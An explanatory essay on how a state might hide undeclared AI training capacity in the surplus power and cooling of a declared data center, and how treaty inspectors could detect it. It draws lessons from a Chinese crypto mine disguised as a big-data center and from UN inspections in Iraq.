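# Hiding AI training capacity inside oversized declared data centers, and how inspectors could detect it

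## How a declared data center could hold more computing than it reports

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers used for training, which builds or changes an AI model, and inference, which runs a finished model for its users. Both require thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will eventually need about as much power as the city of Seattle. Frontier AI development requires hardware on this scale, so proposals for international agreements largely rely on controlling that hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four of them cap the size of a training run, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

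Any ceiling of this kind requires somebody to know where the computing is. States would probably have to declare their large data centers by reporting each site's location, equipment and purpose to a verifying body. But a government could report a site's location truthfully, order more power, cooling and distribution equipment than the reported project needs, and run an unreported training cluster on the surplus. This is diversion, the use of capacity at a declared site for an undeclared purpose.

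The problem is still hypothetical. As of December 2026, no agreement in force requires states to declare their data centers, so it is unsurprising that no publicly documented case of this evasion is known. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) described states as considering agreements, and judged that verifying rules on data-center AI could become possible within a few years given serious effort. In the latest political move, on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). One of its four guardrails has developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and another has independent experts check how developers manage those risks. None mentions declaring data centers. Britain would also need the US and China to join,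 as Krasodomski (2026) pointed out in *How the UK should push for safer AI*.

### Electricity in, heat out

Electricity reaches a site through a grid connection, sometimes alongside power plants on the site itself. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (banks of breakers and switches) divides the current and cuts off a section when there is a fault. The current then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), batteries that carry the load while the backup generators start. Busways (enclosed metal bars that run along the rows) or cables carry it to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes much the same order for an ordinary cloud site, with one power distribution unit for each row of servers.

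*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chain in unusual detail, at a 150-megawatt (MW) site where Meta runs about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards that can each carry about 3 MW. Each main switchboard feeds smaller switchboards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), which feed the racks.

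Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, which a second chain of equipment carries out of the building. In the common design that Epoch AI describes, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the room. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves the heat outdoors, either through a cooling tower that evaporates water or by blowing air over coils. Racks outside AI commonly draw about 10 kW, but a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs liquid cooling because it draws more than 100 kW, too much for large fans and air conditioning to handle. Meta's site uses a different layout. Its halls have no chilled water supply, and two racks beside each compute rack use air to cool its liquid.

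Every device on the power path limits how much power the equipment downstream can draw. *nvPAX* (2026), a paper on allocating power, describes the network as a tree in which no level may draw more than its parent can carry. Ardestani and colleagues note that a panel may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%, so overloading can't sustain a training run that lasts for weeks. Cooling also limits capacity, because chips without enough cooling slow down or stop. The part of the power or cooling system with the lowest capacity therefore sets the limit for the whole site, and an oversized transformer yard is little evidence of extra computing capacity if the chillers can handle only half the load.

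Local equipment can also limit how much extra computing a site can power, so an inspector who finds spare megawatts has to check whether they are all in one place. On Meta's site, the average main switchboard had about 160 kW to spare, but 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kW, and those limited how far operators could raise power across the cluster. Sixty switchboards with 160 kW each have 9.6 MW to spare in total, but that power is spread over twenty halls, and each switchboard could supply only about three more racks. Joining those racks into one hidden training cluster would require laying fiber between them, and Ardestani and colleagues considered even moving existing compute racks impractical for that reason.

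### Ratings, reserves and a small example

Each piece of equipment has a nameplate rating, the maximum load its maker specifies. Adding up the nameplate ratings overstates the load a site can carry, mainly because sites have redundancy, which is spare equipment that keeps them running when a unit fails. Engineers write N+1 for one spare unit and 2N for a full duplicate set. Firm capacity is the load a site can carry with its spare units held in reserve.

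A data center's load can also mean either its IT power or its facility power. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw, while facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. People usually quote PUE as a yearly average, but comparing capacities calls for peak PUE, the ratio at full load. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4 for large AI sites, the average of two industry estimates (1.35 and 1.44).

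Suppose a state declares a site with 10,000 GB200 chips that draw up to 1.2 kW each, or 12 MW in all. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, and by another 1.14 for network switches and other equipment outside the servers. This brings the declared IT power to about 21 MW, and at a peak PUE of 1.4 the facility power is about 29 MW. Suppose inspectors then find the following equipment, with one spare unit of each kind.

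| Equipment | Installed | Total nameplate | Firm capacity | IT power it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers | 4 × 20 MW | 80 MW | 60 MW | 43 MW (60 ÷ 1.4) |
| UPS units, for IT only | 6 × 10 MW | 60 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Cooling units | 5 × 10 MW of heat | 50 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |

Cooling limits the site to 40 MW of IT power, although someone looking only at the transformers might report an 80 MW site for a 29 MW project. The declared IT load is 21 MW, which leaves 19 MW, enough for about 9,000 more chips of the same kind. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^25 in about two weeks, but would need more than three years for 10^27. How much a given surplus matters therefore depends heavily on where an agreement sets its FLOP limit.

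An inspector needs to estimate how many undeclared chips could fit both with the spare cooling units held in reserve and with them running. A commercial operator keeps them in reserve because customers pay for reliability. But a training run can restart from its last checkpoint after an outage, so a government might accept the risk and run every unit at once. The cooling would then support 50 MW, and the number of undeclared chips the site could hold would rise to nearly 14,000.

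Numbers from real sites are less clean. Meta's site has sixty main switchboards of 3 MW each, for a total nameplate of 180 MW. Meta's planners used to count 2.5 MW of each switchboard as IT power, or 150 MW in total. For this cluster they counted 2.7 MW and left 0.3 MW for cooling, which raised the planned IT power to 162 MW. The new assumption added 12 MW without any new switchboards. In hot weather, cooling sometimes used more power than planned, which left less for the chips. The ratings of the panels below a switchboard can also, by design, add up to more than the switchboard can carry, so an inspector who summed the panel ratings could get an even larger total.

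### Diversion at a known site

In the example, the declared project gives a lawful reason for every purchase order. It is normal to buy transformers and chillers for a data center and to pay for room to grow, and ordinary operators also leave a good deal of capacity unused. The undeclared chips could stand in the same hall as the declared ones or in a separate hall. Inspectors would need to count and identify racks in a shared hall, or check whether the building matches its plans if the hall is separate. The International Atomic Energy Agency already makes the second kind of check at nuclear facilities. In this procedure, called design information verification, inspectors compare a facility with its declared plans during and after construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggests the same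 check for hidden rooms in data centers, but only as a supplement that cannot settle compliance by itself.

With a secret site, unlike a declared one, inspectors must first find the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably pick out data centers above about 10 MW, mostly by their cooling equipment. That much power can run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Smaller sites increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings, and deliberate concealment makes even large ones harder to find.

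Inspectors already know where a declared site is, and they may go inside. But the usual signs of a data center are less useful there. Rows of chillers, a large substation and a load that stays flat day and night would be suspicious at a supposed warehouse, but they are normal at a declared data center. Even elsewhere, Koopmanschap and Barten note, the size of a load does not identify a site as AI, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw power around the clock. Epoch AI adds that once a data center is running, outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the computing inside. Diversion therefore seems harder to detect by satellite than a secret site, but easier to detect for an inspector with a floor plan and permission to open doors. Detection will probably depend more on how much access inspectors have than on any sensor.

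Researchers have drawn the line between known and unknown computing in several ways. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, separated unauthorized training runs, including those at known data centers, from unauthorized data centers. Diversion fits awkwardly there, since the building is authorized and the hardware is not. Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster, which is the computing equipment, from the data center that houses it. That gives them three cases:

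- undeclared uses of declared clusters;
- undeclared clusters inside known data centers;
- undeclared clusters that stand alone.

Running a forbidden job on reported chips belongs to the first case, and diversion to undeclared chips belongs to the second.

A method built for one of these cases can miss another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data center and the outside world, so that the operator can later show that declared work accounts for it. The proposal addresses undeclared work on known clusters, but not undeclared hardware. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines facilities that a state might hide on the seabed, where the difficulty is finding them. Methods designed for either problem could miss a second cluster behind a wall at a declared site. Baker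 and colleagues also warn that violations too small to notice in each category could add up to a large one.

A state with 19 MW to spare could use it for hidden computing only if it had undeclared chips. It would also need servers, storage and network switches for them; on Meta's site, the network that links the chips takes 8 to 9% of the power. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips instead of electricity partly because electricity has so many other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. But chip records have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough attempt to trace their owners. As long as those gaps remain, spare capacity at a declared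 site is worth inspecting, though it is evidence only of an opportunity to violate the agreement.

### Three records to compare

An inspector can compare the declaration with the equipment delivered and the electricity metered. This comparison is called reconciliation, and any capacity or electricity it leaves unexplained is called the residual.

An inspector can use the declaration to work out what else to expect, including the IT power implied by the number and type of chips, as in the example above. But the declaration is a claim by the party under inspection, and it can be false even if it is internally consistent.

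Orders, shipping papers, suppliers' documents and the nameplates on machines show what equipment was delivered. Baker and colleagues count suppliers' information among the useful leads, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. These records limit what a site could run but don't show what it does run. Even a site with no apparent surplus could hold more chips than inspectors would estimate by dividing its power supply by the full power of one chip. One reason is that operators install more equipment than the supply could run at full power, because servers seldom all peak together. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) measures this with an oversubscription ratio, the maximum power of the installed IT equipment divided by the power supplied. Chips can also run below full power. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that Meta's power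 budget would hold about 74,000 GB200 chips at full power or 86,000 at 80%, with the larger number doing about 11% more computing.

Of the three records, only metered electricity measures what the site did. A meter at the grid connection misses any power generated on site, and Epoch AI reports that Stargate Abilene was to rely on its own natural gas generation at first. No meter can detect a cluster that hasn't been switched on yet. Meters also record only total electricity use, not which chips used it or why. Wasil and colleagues thought inspectors could estimate FLOP from a site's energy use, but cautioned that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations.

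The 10,000 declared chips in the example would need 29 MW of facility power at peak. Large AI sites typically average 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a site with only the declared chips would average about 18 to 23 MW. A site that drew a steady 29 MW would stay within its declared peak while using 6 to 12 MW more than expected. The declared chips could be working unusually hard, or the site could be running another 2,000 to 4,000 chips at full power.

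## Fuzhou, China: a Bitcoin mine presented as a big-data center

Meter readings help an inspector only if someone reports them unaltered and in the right category. Officials in Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province (not the better-known Fuzhou in Fujian), did neither. From 2017 to 2020, a company ran a cryptocurrency mine there that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. Mining means running computers around the clock on calculations that earn new units of a currency such as Bitcoin. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, promoted the company as a big-data business and had city departments falsify the statistics on its power use.

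### What the city approved

The project began with a trip to Germany in 2017. Xiao's delegation helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer computing service center", according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021). The parties were a high-tech zone in Fuzhou, a local company called Chuangshiji Technology and a foreign one called Genesis Mining. (Chuangshiji is Chinese for Genesis, so some English reports call the local company Genesis Technology.)

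According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), the city was to provide land, resources and political support, Chuangshiji was to build and run the halls, and Genesis Mining was to supply the machines. The city announced a site of 3.2 million square feet with room for half a million "super servers", but did not explicitly say that they were for mining. By then Genesis Mining and Lin Qingxing, who controlled Chuangshiji, had set up a $600 million data center in Fuzhou with room for 24,000 mining machines.

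The big-data label hid little, because one of the world's largest Bitcoin mining companies had signed the agreement under its own name. The label mattered more from 2018, when the central government asked local governments to help mining companies leave the market and banned new mining projects under any guise. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023) reports that Xiao kept supporting the company. He illegally requested subsidies for it and pushed government agencies to provide more than 2.4 billion yuan (about $354 million) in loans, guarantees and other financing, which helped it build a new data center. *Former adviser jailed for bribery* (Cao, 2023) reports that the court that later sentenced him also found he had guaranteed electricity for mining businesses.

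The city therefore had a lot to lose if anyone identified the mine. It had lent its credit to the company and expected jobs, taxes and growth in return. Lin recalled telling Xiao that Fuzhou needed a calling card for its digital economy, and that this would also be a political achievement. He added that he was willing to return the favor.

### What the site ran

The company operated about 160,000 machines a day. That number, the figure of a tenth of the city's electricity and the account of the falsified statistics all come from one documentary, which the party's anti-corruption commission made with the state broadcaster, CCTV. It aired on 8 January 2023, after Xiao had pleaded guilty (Caixin, *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban*, 2022) but before he was sentenced. A defendant awaiting sentence has little reason to dispute what a state program attributes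 to him, so his confession adds little to the commission's account.

A civil lawsuit is a better check on the scale. Genesis Mining sued Chuangshiji for the return of 560,000 graphics cards and 60,580 Antminer S9s, machines built only to mine Bitcoin. The courts ordered Chuangshiji to return 485,681 cards, all of one model, according to The Block's *China Supreme Court sides with Genesis Mining*. Miners usually mount several cards in one machine. With six cards per machine, the 560,000 cards and the Antminers would add up to about 154,000 machines, so the documentary's 160,000 is at least plausible.

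At 120 watts per card and 1.3 kW per Antminer, which is close to the makers' ratings, the same equipment would draw about 145 MW before cooling. That is roughly as much as Meta's 150 MW AI site.

Xiao hid this load by telling departments to make up statistics and to change the category in which they recorded the company's electricity use. Shen (2023), in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*, adds that he instructed the company to "put up a performance" when other officials visited or inspected. Press accounts of the documentary do not name the departments or the categories, or mention any tampering with the meters. Somebody was evidently still billing for the power, because when Chuangshiji and Genesis Mining fell out in 2018, Chuangshiji accused Genesis Mining of not paying its electricity bills.

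Press reports of the verdict cover the subsidies, funding and electricity supply, but not the false statistics. The evidence that the city supported a mine is therefore much stronger than the evidence of exactly how officials disguised its power use.

### Exposure and punishment

Neither the party's announcements nor the press accounts of the documentary and the trial explain what led investigators to the mine.

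The mine most likely came to light through the lawsuit. In September 2018 Chuangshiji stopped paying Genesis Mining the mining proceeds, and later redirected them to itself. Genesis Mining sued in Fuzhou's court in May 2019. Unnamed people familiar with the case told The Block that the local government protected Lin at first, and that Genesis Mining then raised the matter through the German embassy. Jiangxi's high court ordered the return of the cards in 2020. On 23 June 2021 China's Supreme People's Court refused to reopen the case, and described the operation of the Fuzhou data center as essentially using computers to win virtual currency.

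The party opened its investigation of Xiao in May 2021, after the provincial judgment but before the Supreme Court's ruling. By then, judges in Jiangxi had been handling a dispute over more than half a million pieces of mining equipment for up to two years. The courts had the information, but either it didn't reach anyone with both the authority and the wish to act on it, or it did and that person waited.

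Other explanations also fit the dates. The central government announced a nationwide crackdown on mining in the same month, May 2021, which may have made the mine a target. Investigators could also have started with Xiao's bribes, which went back to 2008 and mostly involved construction contracts, development projects and promotions. According to a Chinese journalist whom TechNode cites, some people in the industry suspected instead that the Fuzhou dispute contributed to the national ban. None of these accounts attributes the mine's discovery to a meter reading or a site visit.

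Xiao left his Fuzhou post in March 2021, according to Caixin's *Warrant Issued for Ex-Jiangxi Party Leader Linked to Alleged Crypto Crimes* (2021), and the party expelled him that November. Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption* reports that he was the first official the party had expelled over alleged corruption linked to cryptocurrency mining. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes of more than 125 million yuan, and to six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered his support for mining. Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (2023) describes him as the most senior official punished for such support. Police also arrested Lin and sealed the company's main buildings.

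### What an outside inspector would have seen

Suppose an international inspector had arrived in 2019 with the raw meter data and a right to enter the buildings.

The raw data would have exposed the false statistics, though how easily depends on the method. If a department reported less electricity than the company used, the city's total would fall short of the power that entered the city over its transmission lines. A gap of up to a tenth would be hard to explain as losses in the wires. But if a department moved the company's use into another category, the total would still balance. The inspector would then need readings for individual customers and would have to match the large customers to buildings.

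Those readings would not have shown that the site was a mine, since a supercomputing center also draws a steady load. The city had lied about the project's purpose but had been fairly open about its size, so the power draw might even have matched the declaration. 145 MW spread over the half a million servers the city had announced comes to 290 watts each, which is normal for a server. An inspector who compared only the declared number of machines with the metered electricity could have found no discrepancy.

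An inspector walking through the halls would quickly have recognized the mine, because an Antminer S9 can't run a database or a weather model. The graphics cards are less conclusive, because people also use them for games and other computing, so an inspector would have had to look at the equipment around them. Mining machines exchange very little data and need only cheap network equipment and almost no storage. A cloud-computing business with half a million graphics cards would need a lot of network equipment and storage.

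An employee told a Chinese newspaper, which The Block quotes, that on some days seven or eight groups of guests toured the site to learn from the company's success. Many of these guests presumably had no reason to be suspicious, and the company had instructions to stage a show for those who did. The company could not have moved 160,000 machines out before a visit, but it could have kept most of the doors shut, so a right of entry is worth much more if the inspector chooses which rooms to see.

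Meter data would have helped reveal power use behind the shut doors. If the rooms on the tour drew 5 MW and the meter at the grid connection showed 145 MW, the inspector could have asked to see where the other 140 MW went. This comparison requires measurements inside the site as well as at its boundary, but it doesn't depend on anyone's statistics or require the inspector to know in advance what is behind the doors.

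Interviews could also have revealed the mine. The company laid off more than 1,000 people when it closed, and many of them must have known what the machines did. The secret lasted because the people who knew it had reasons to keep quiet. Genesis Mining, the partner with the most detailed knowledge, went to court only after it had stopped getting paid.

China's response relied on similar checks. A September 2021 notice banned promoting mining in the name of the digital economy and called for distinguishing it from big data and cloud computing, according to gov.cn. It also had data-center operators sign pledges not to mine. The authorities promised to analyze abnormal electricity use and inspect large users on site, according to SHINE's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'*. Other places needed these checks too. By October 2021, the crackdown had uncovered hundreds of miners using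 electricity at public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement could not rely on recognizing forbidden equipment on sight, because undeclared training can run on the same chips as declared inference, in identical racks. They would have to find out what the chips were computing, and power draw may offer some clues.

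Outside network traffic would also be less useful for detecting hidden AI training than for detecting mining. Miners get paid only if they stay in contact with other computers on the currency's network, usually through a mining pool, which combines the work of many miners. Investigators can look for that traffic, but a training run can proceed without such contact once its data are on the site.

Unlike mining, AI training requires chips to exchange data constantly, which takes fast switches and a lot of fiber between the racks. An inspector who found such a network in a hall declared as empty or as storage would have strong evidence of a hidden cluster, but the same network would look normal in a hall declared for AI.

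The Fuzhou case also differs from diversion because the authorities misreported the purpose of an entire site rather than the number of machines beside a real project. Comparing quantities should work better against diversion than it would have in Fuzhou, where the declaration was large enough to cover everything.

The most important difference is probably that Xiao was hiding the mine from his own national government, which had courts, police and a disciplinary commission that could remove him from office. Even so, the investigation came about three years after the national restrictions of 2018. International inspectors would have none of those powers, and the government they were checking might control the grid company, the statistics office and the customs records. A foreign supplier with a grievance could hardly rely on that government's courts.

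A national government could also submit a false declaration unknowingly. If an agreement had been in force in 2019, Beijing might have relied on the city's numbers and reported a big-data center in Fuzhou. Inspectors would therefore have reason to take readings directly from the meters even in a country they trusted, and they could not tell from a mismatch alone whether the national government or a city had lied.

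## Iraq, 1991 to 1995: power supply and imports that exceeded the stated purpose

Fuzhou's officials announced a project large enough to account for the mine's power use. But when UN inspectors asked Iraq about two secret weapons plants, it gave civilian purposes that were far too modest to explain the electrical supply at one plant or the bacterial nutrients imported for the program that the other plant belonged to.

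In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, its longer-range missiles and its means of making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear sites. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

### A transformer factory with more than 100 megawatts

IAEA inspectors first visited Tarmiya, an industrial site on the Tigris north of Baghdad, on 20 May 1991. Bombs had wrecked much of it and Iraq had removed the machinery. Iraq said the site had made transformers. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the team noticed a huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted transformer production.

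Two other inspectors, Davis and Kay, described the supply in more detail in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). A 175 MW substation fed two buildings beside the main hall, and these buildings held 132 transformers of 1 MW each. The transformers supplied the switchgear in the hall, so they were not stock for sale. The supply was not far below the power of Meta's five-building AI site, and it went into one hall of 80 by 120 meters.

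The inspectors also looked for the metal-shaping and coil-winding machines that a transformer factory would need. The hall clearly had no such capacity, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). The hall did have purified, cooled water and two platforms, each 60 meters long, with room for about a hundred large machines.

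Those machines were electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium. Bombs need uranium-235, a lighter form that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. A separator sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two forms land in different collectors. The method uses a lot of electricity per gram of product. The United States used it during the Second World War and later abandoned it for another process.

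The power supply at Tarmiya ruled out transformers, but after the first visit the inspectors still did not know what the site was for. Then reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up and moving large discs, which turned out to be magnets, and a defector described a huge separation project. Veterans of the American wartime program studied the inspectors' photographs of the buildings. On 28 June inspectors photographed about a hundred trucks carrying the equipment away, and on 7 July Iraq declared the program.

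The IAEA inspectors correctly identified Tarmiya's purpose but wrongly concluded that it had never operated and was 6 to 18 months from starting. Davis and Kay later reported that eight of a planned 70 separators had been running when the bombing began. Iraq declared about 600 grams of product, enriched to an average of 4%, far below weapons grade. If power use is proportional to the number of separators, those eight needed about 15 MW of the 132 MW installed. An output estimate based on the transformers would therefore have been about nine times the actual figure, while the inspectors, who saw an empty hall, estimated zero. Meter records of the power used could have narrowed that range.

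Comparing power and cooling with the stated purpose also worked at smaller sites. At Al Hamath, an Iraqi officer told inspectors that two tall halls were for truck maintenance, and Iraqi officials later called them a machine shop. The halls shared a power supply of more than 1 MW and a sizable water-cooling system, too much for either use, and one of the overhead cranes was strongly magnetized. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

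Al Hamath stood just outside Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research center. Of these cases, Tuwaitha is the closest to diversion. IAEA inspectors had visited it twice a year before the war, but the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne. Iraq had built several generations of separators elsewhere on the site. One laboratory building had a 7.4 MW power supply, which inspectors found excessive for the building's size and declared use once they were able to examine it. Davis and Kay explain that safeguards before the war covered declared nuclear material, not whole facilities. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere.

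### What intelligence had missed

Satellites and spies did no better than the regular inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Tarmiya had no security fence and no visible electrical capacity. It needed no fence because the whole area was a military zone, and its power came through an underground line from a substation several kilometers away. During the war, analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They recognized its importance only after a US plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building and hundreds of people rushed to carry equipment out.

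Davis and Kay say that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all made a major error by not considering electromagnetic separation. Most experts thought the method hopelessly inefficient. But Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power that often went unused, and modern electronics had made the machines more reliable. Analysts who had ruled out the one process that needed so much electricity had little reason to ask where Iraq was using its power.

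Engineers outside Iraq must have known how many megawatts Tarmiya would have, because a Yugoslav firm had built its buildings and utilities to Iraqi specifications. A rule requiring contractors to report large electrical installations might have drawn attention to the site years earlier, although somebody would still have had to compare the reported capacity with the site's stated purpose.

Such comparisons can also support a declaration. Inspectors later visited the factories that had made the separator parts and worked out how much each could have produced. The possible output matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared by then, according to the report on the fourth nuclear inspection, which the United Nations circulated in August 1991.

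### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had a biological weapons program. It admitted only to basic military research by ten people, who had produced ten papers. The first strong evidence against this account came from purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria.

An Iraqi state import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said that the medium was for hospitals, which use it to identify patients' infections. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's report of that April, gives the figures needed to compare the purchase with what hospitals needed and, separately, with what inspectors found.

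| Step | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Imported in 1988 | 39,000 kg |
| Declared hospital use, at most 200 kg a year for 5 years | 1,000 kg |
| Imported beyond hospital need (39,000 − 1,000) | 38,000 kg |
| Found in storage in Iraq | 22,000 kg |
| Unaccounted for (39,000 − 22,000) | 17,000 kg |

The five-year limit comes from the manufacturer, which guaranteed the medium for four to five years. Even 1,000 kg is a generous estimate of the hospitals' need for these imports, because the health ministry kept buying its own medium in small amounts through its usual channel. The missing 17 tonnes alone would have supplied the hospitals for 85 years.

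No reasonable correction would eliminate the first gap. If Iraq's hospitals had used five times as much as Iraq declared, the need would rise to 5 tonnes, leaving 34 tonnes unexplained. To use up the shipment before it expired, they would have had to use 39 times the declared amount. The size of the second gap depends on how accurately inspectors weighed the stored medium, but a 10% weighing error would change it by only about 2 tonnes.

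Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. It said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, no medium had gone to places without riots, such as the Baghdad region. Iraq also had not sent replacements to the looted hospitals, though it had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. It eventually produced delivery documents, but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

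The details of the order didn't fit hospitals either. Diagnostic laboratories buy medium in packages of up to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The types of medium that hospitals use most were missing, and the types that were included suited anthrax and botulinum bacteria. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which makes a one-time mistake an unlikely explanation.

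In April 1995 UNSCOM drew a fairly careful conclusion from this evidence, reporting a high risk that Iraq had bought and partly used the materials for biological weapons. Inspectors couldn't tell from the missing medium where Iraq had used it, or whether anyone had put the product into a bomb.

### Al Hakam

Suspicion centered on Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said it had built to make protein for animal feed. Wartime intelligence and bombers had missed it entirely, according to Cordesman (1998). By 1995 inspectors knew about the plant and had cameras there, so the dispute was over its original purpose.

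The site's design had several expensive features that a feed plant doesn't need. The animal house had fine filters on the air going in and out, which are useful for experiments with infectious agents. Iraq said the filters were to stop animal diseases from spreading. According to a potential supplier, Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it said it had lost that page. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, by naming another site as its destination. Iraq described the plant as one of the world's largest of its type but could not show that it had ever publicly announced it.

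FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* reports that UNSCOM reviewed all its evidence in autumn 1994 and tried to reconcile the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired with their known uses. It then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995. Iraq denied everything and repeated the denial in a new declaration in March. On 1 July it admitted to an offensive program that had produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam.

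Iraq still denied having put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for production and medium consumption to make the missing tonnes appear accounted for. An inspector should be wary when a revised declaration closes a gap this neatly, unless someone else's records support it. The reconciliation had helped to expose the production of agents, but Iraq disclosed the weapons only in August, after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the military industries, left the country. It then withdrew its earlier account and also disclosed further agents and sites.

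### The same subtraction for a data center

The growth-medium comparison worked mainly because the gap was so large. Hospital need was also small and easy to estimate, and there was no legitimate reason to keep decades' worth of a product that spoils. In addition, UNSCOM had asked the governments of former suppliers for information, and in several cases their answers contradicted Iraq's.

Supplier records could also exist for transformers, chillers and power supplies, at least where a state imports them. If it buys from its own manufacturers, the government under inspection may control both the buyers' and the suppliers' records, much as Fuzhou's officials controlled the statistics. Inspectors may not get answers about foreign purchases either. UNSCOM had the authority of the Security Council, which approved a system for monitoring Iraq's weapons-related trade in 1996 (Resolution 1051, described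 in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*). Yet UNSCOM reported to the United Nations in January 1999 that it was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought.

An AI agreement would have to create such a channel. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes hardware inventories for data centers, listing chips, servers, network equipment and cooling systems. She rates their feasibility as low because no existing international body could demand them. Her list omits transformers and backup power supplies, and Tarmiya is a good reason to add them. Since the operator would write the inventory, inspectors would also need suppliers' delivery records to check it against. States already share extra trade data with the IAEA through a voluntary scheme.

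Need is harder to estimate for a data center than for a hospital. Inspectors can calculate the power that the declared chips require, but they must also allow for spare units, future growth and the capacity that ordinary operators leave unused. In the earlier example of 10,000 declared chips, the site could support 1.9 times its declared IT load, compared with a ratio of 39 for the growth medium. An ordinary plan to double the data center within three years would explain its whole surplus. The uncertainty comes much more from the operator's intentions than from measurement error.

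A surplus is strong evidence of diversion only if honest operators rarely have one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one declared site in 100 is built for diversion, that 90% of those sites have a surplus this large, and that 45% of honest sites do too. Finding the surplus then doubles the odds of diversion, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. Now suppose, with the other figures unchanged, that only one honest buyer in 1,000 would order so far beyond its needs, as Iraq did with the medium. The odds then rise 900-fold, and the probability reaches about 90%.

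The second subtraction, deliveries minus what inspectors find, looks more promising for data centers. Suppose suppliers shipped twelve chillers to a site and inspectors count eight. Redundancy can't explain the difference, because spare chillers would also be there. The operator may have resold the other four or sent them to another declared project, and inspectors could easily check either explanation. If neither is true, the chillers may be cooling something at a place the state has not declared. This comparison would be less useful for detecting diversion at the site itself, because inspectors would find all twelve chillers there.

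Equipment of the wrong type could also reveal a hidden project, as the 100 kg drums did. For example, a hall declared for ordinary cloud storage might contain liquid cooling.

### What analysts made of the gaps before 2003

Iraq revised its biological declarations several times after 1995, but the figures still did not balance. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had imported enough yeast extract, a growth ingredient, to make three to four times as much anthrax as it had declared. That is an upper limit, since some of the extract could have spoiled or gone unused. In January 1999 UNSCOM reported to the United Nations that it could not present a balance for the biological program because neither side of the balance had a firm basis.

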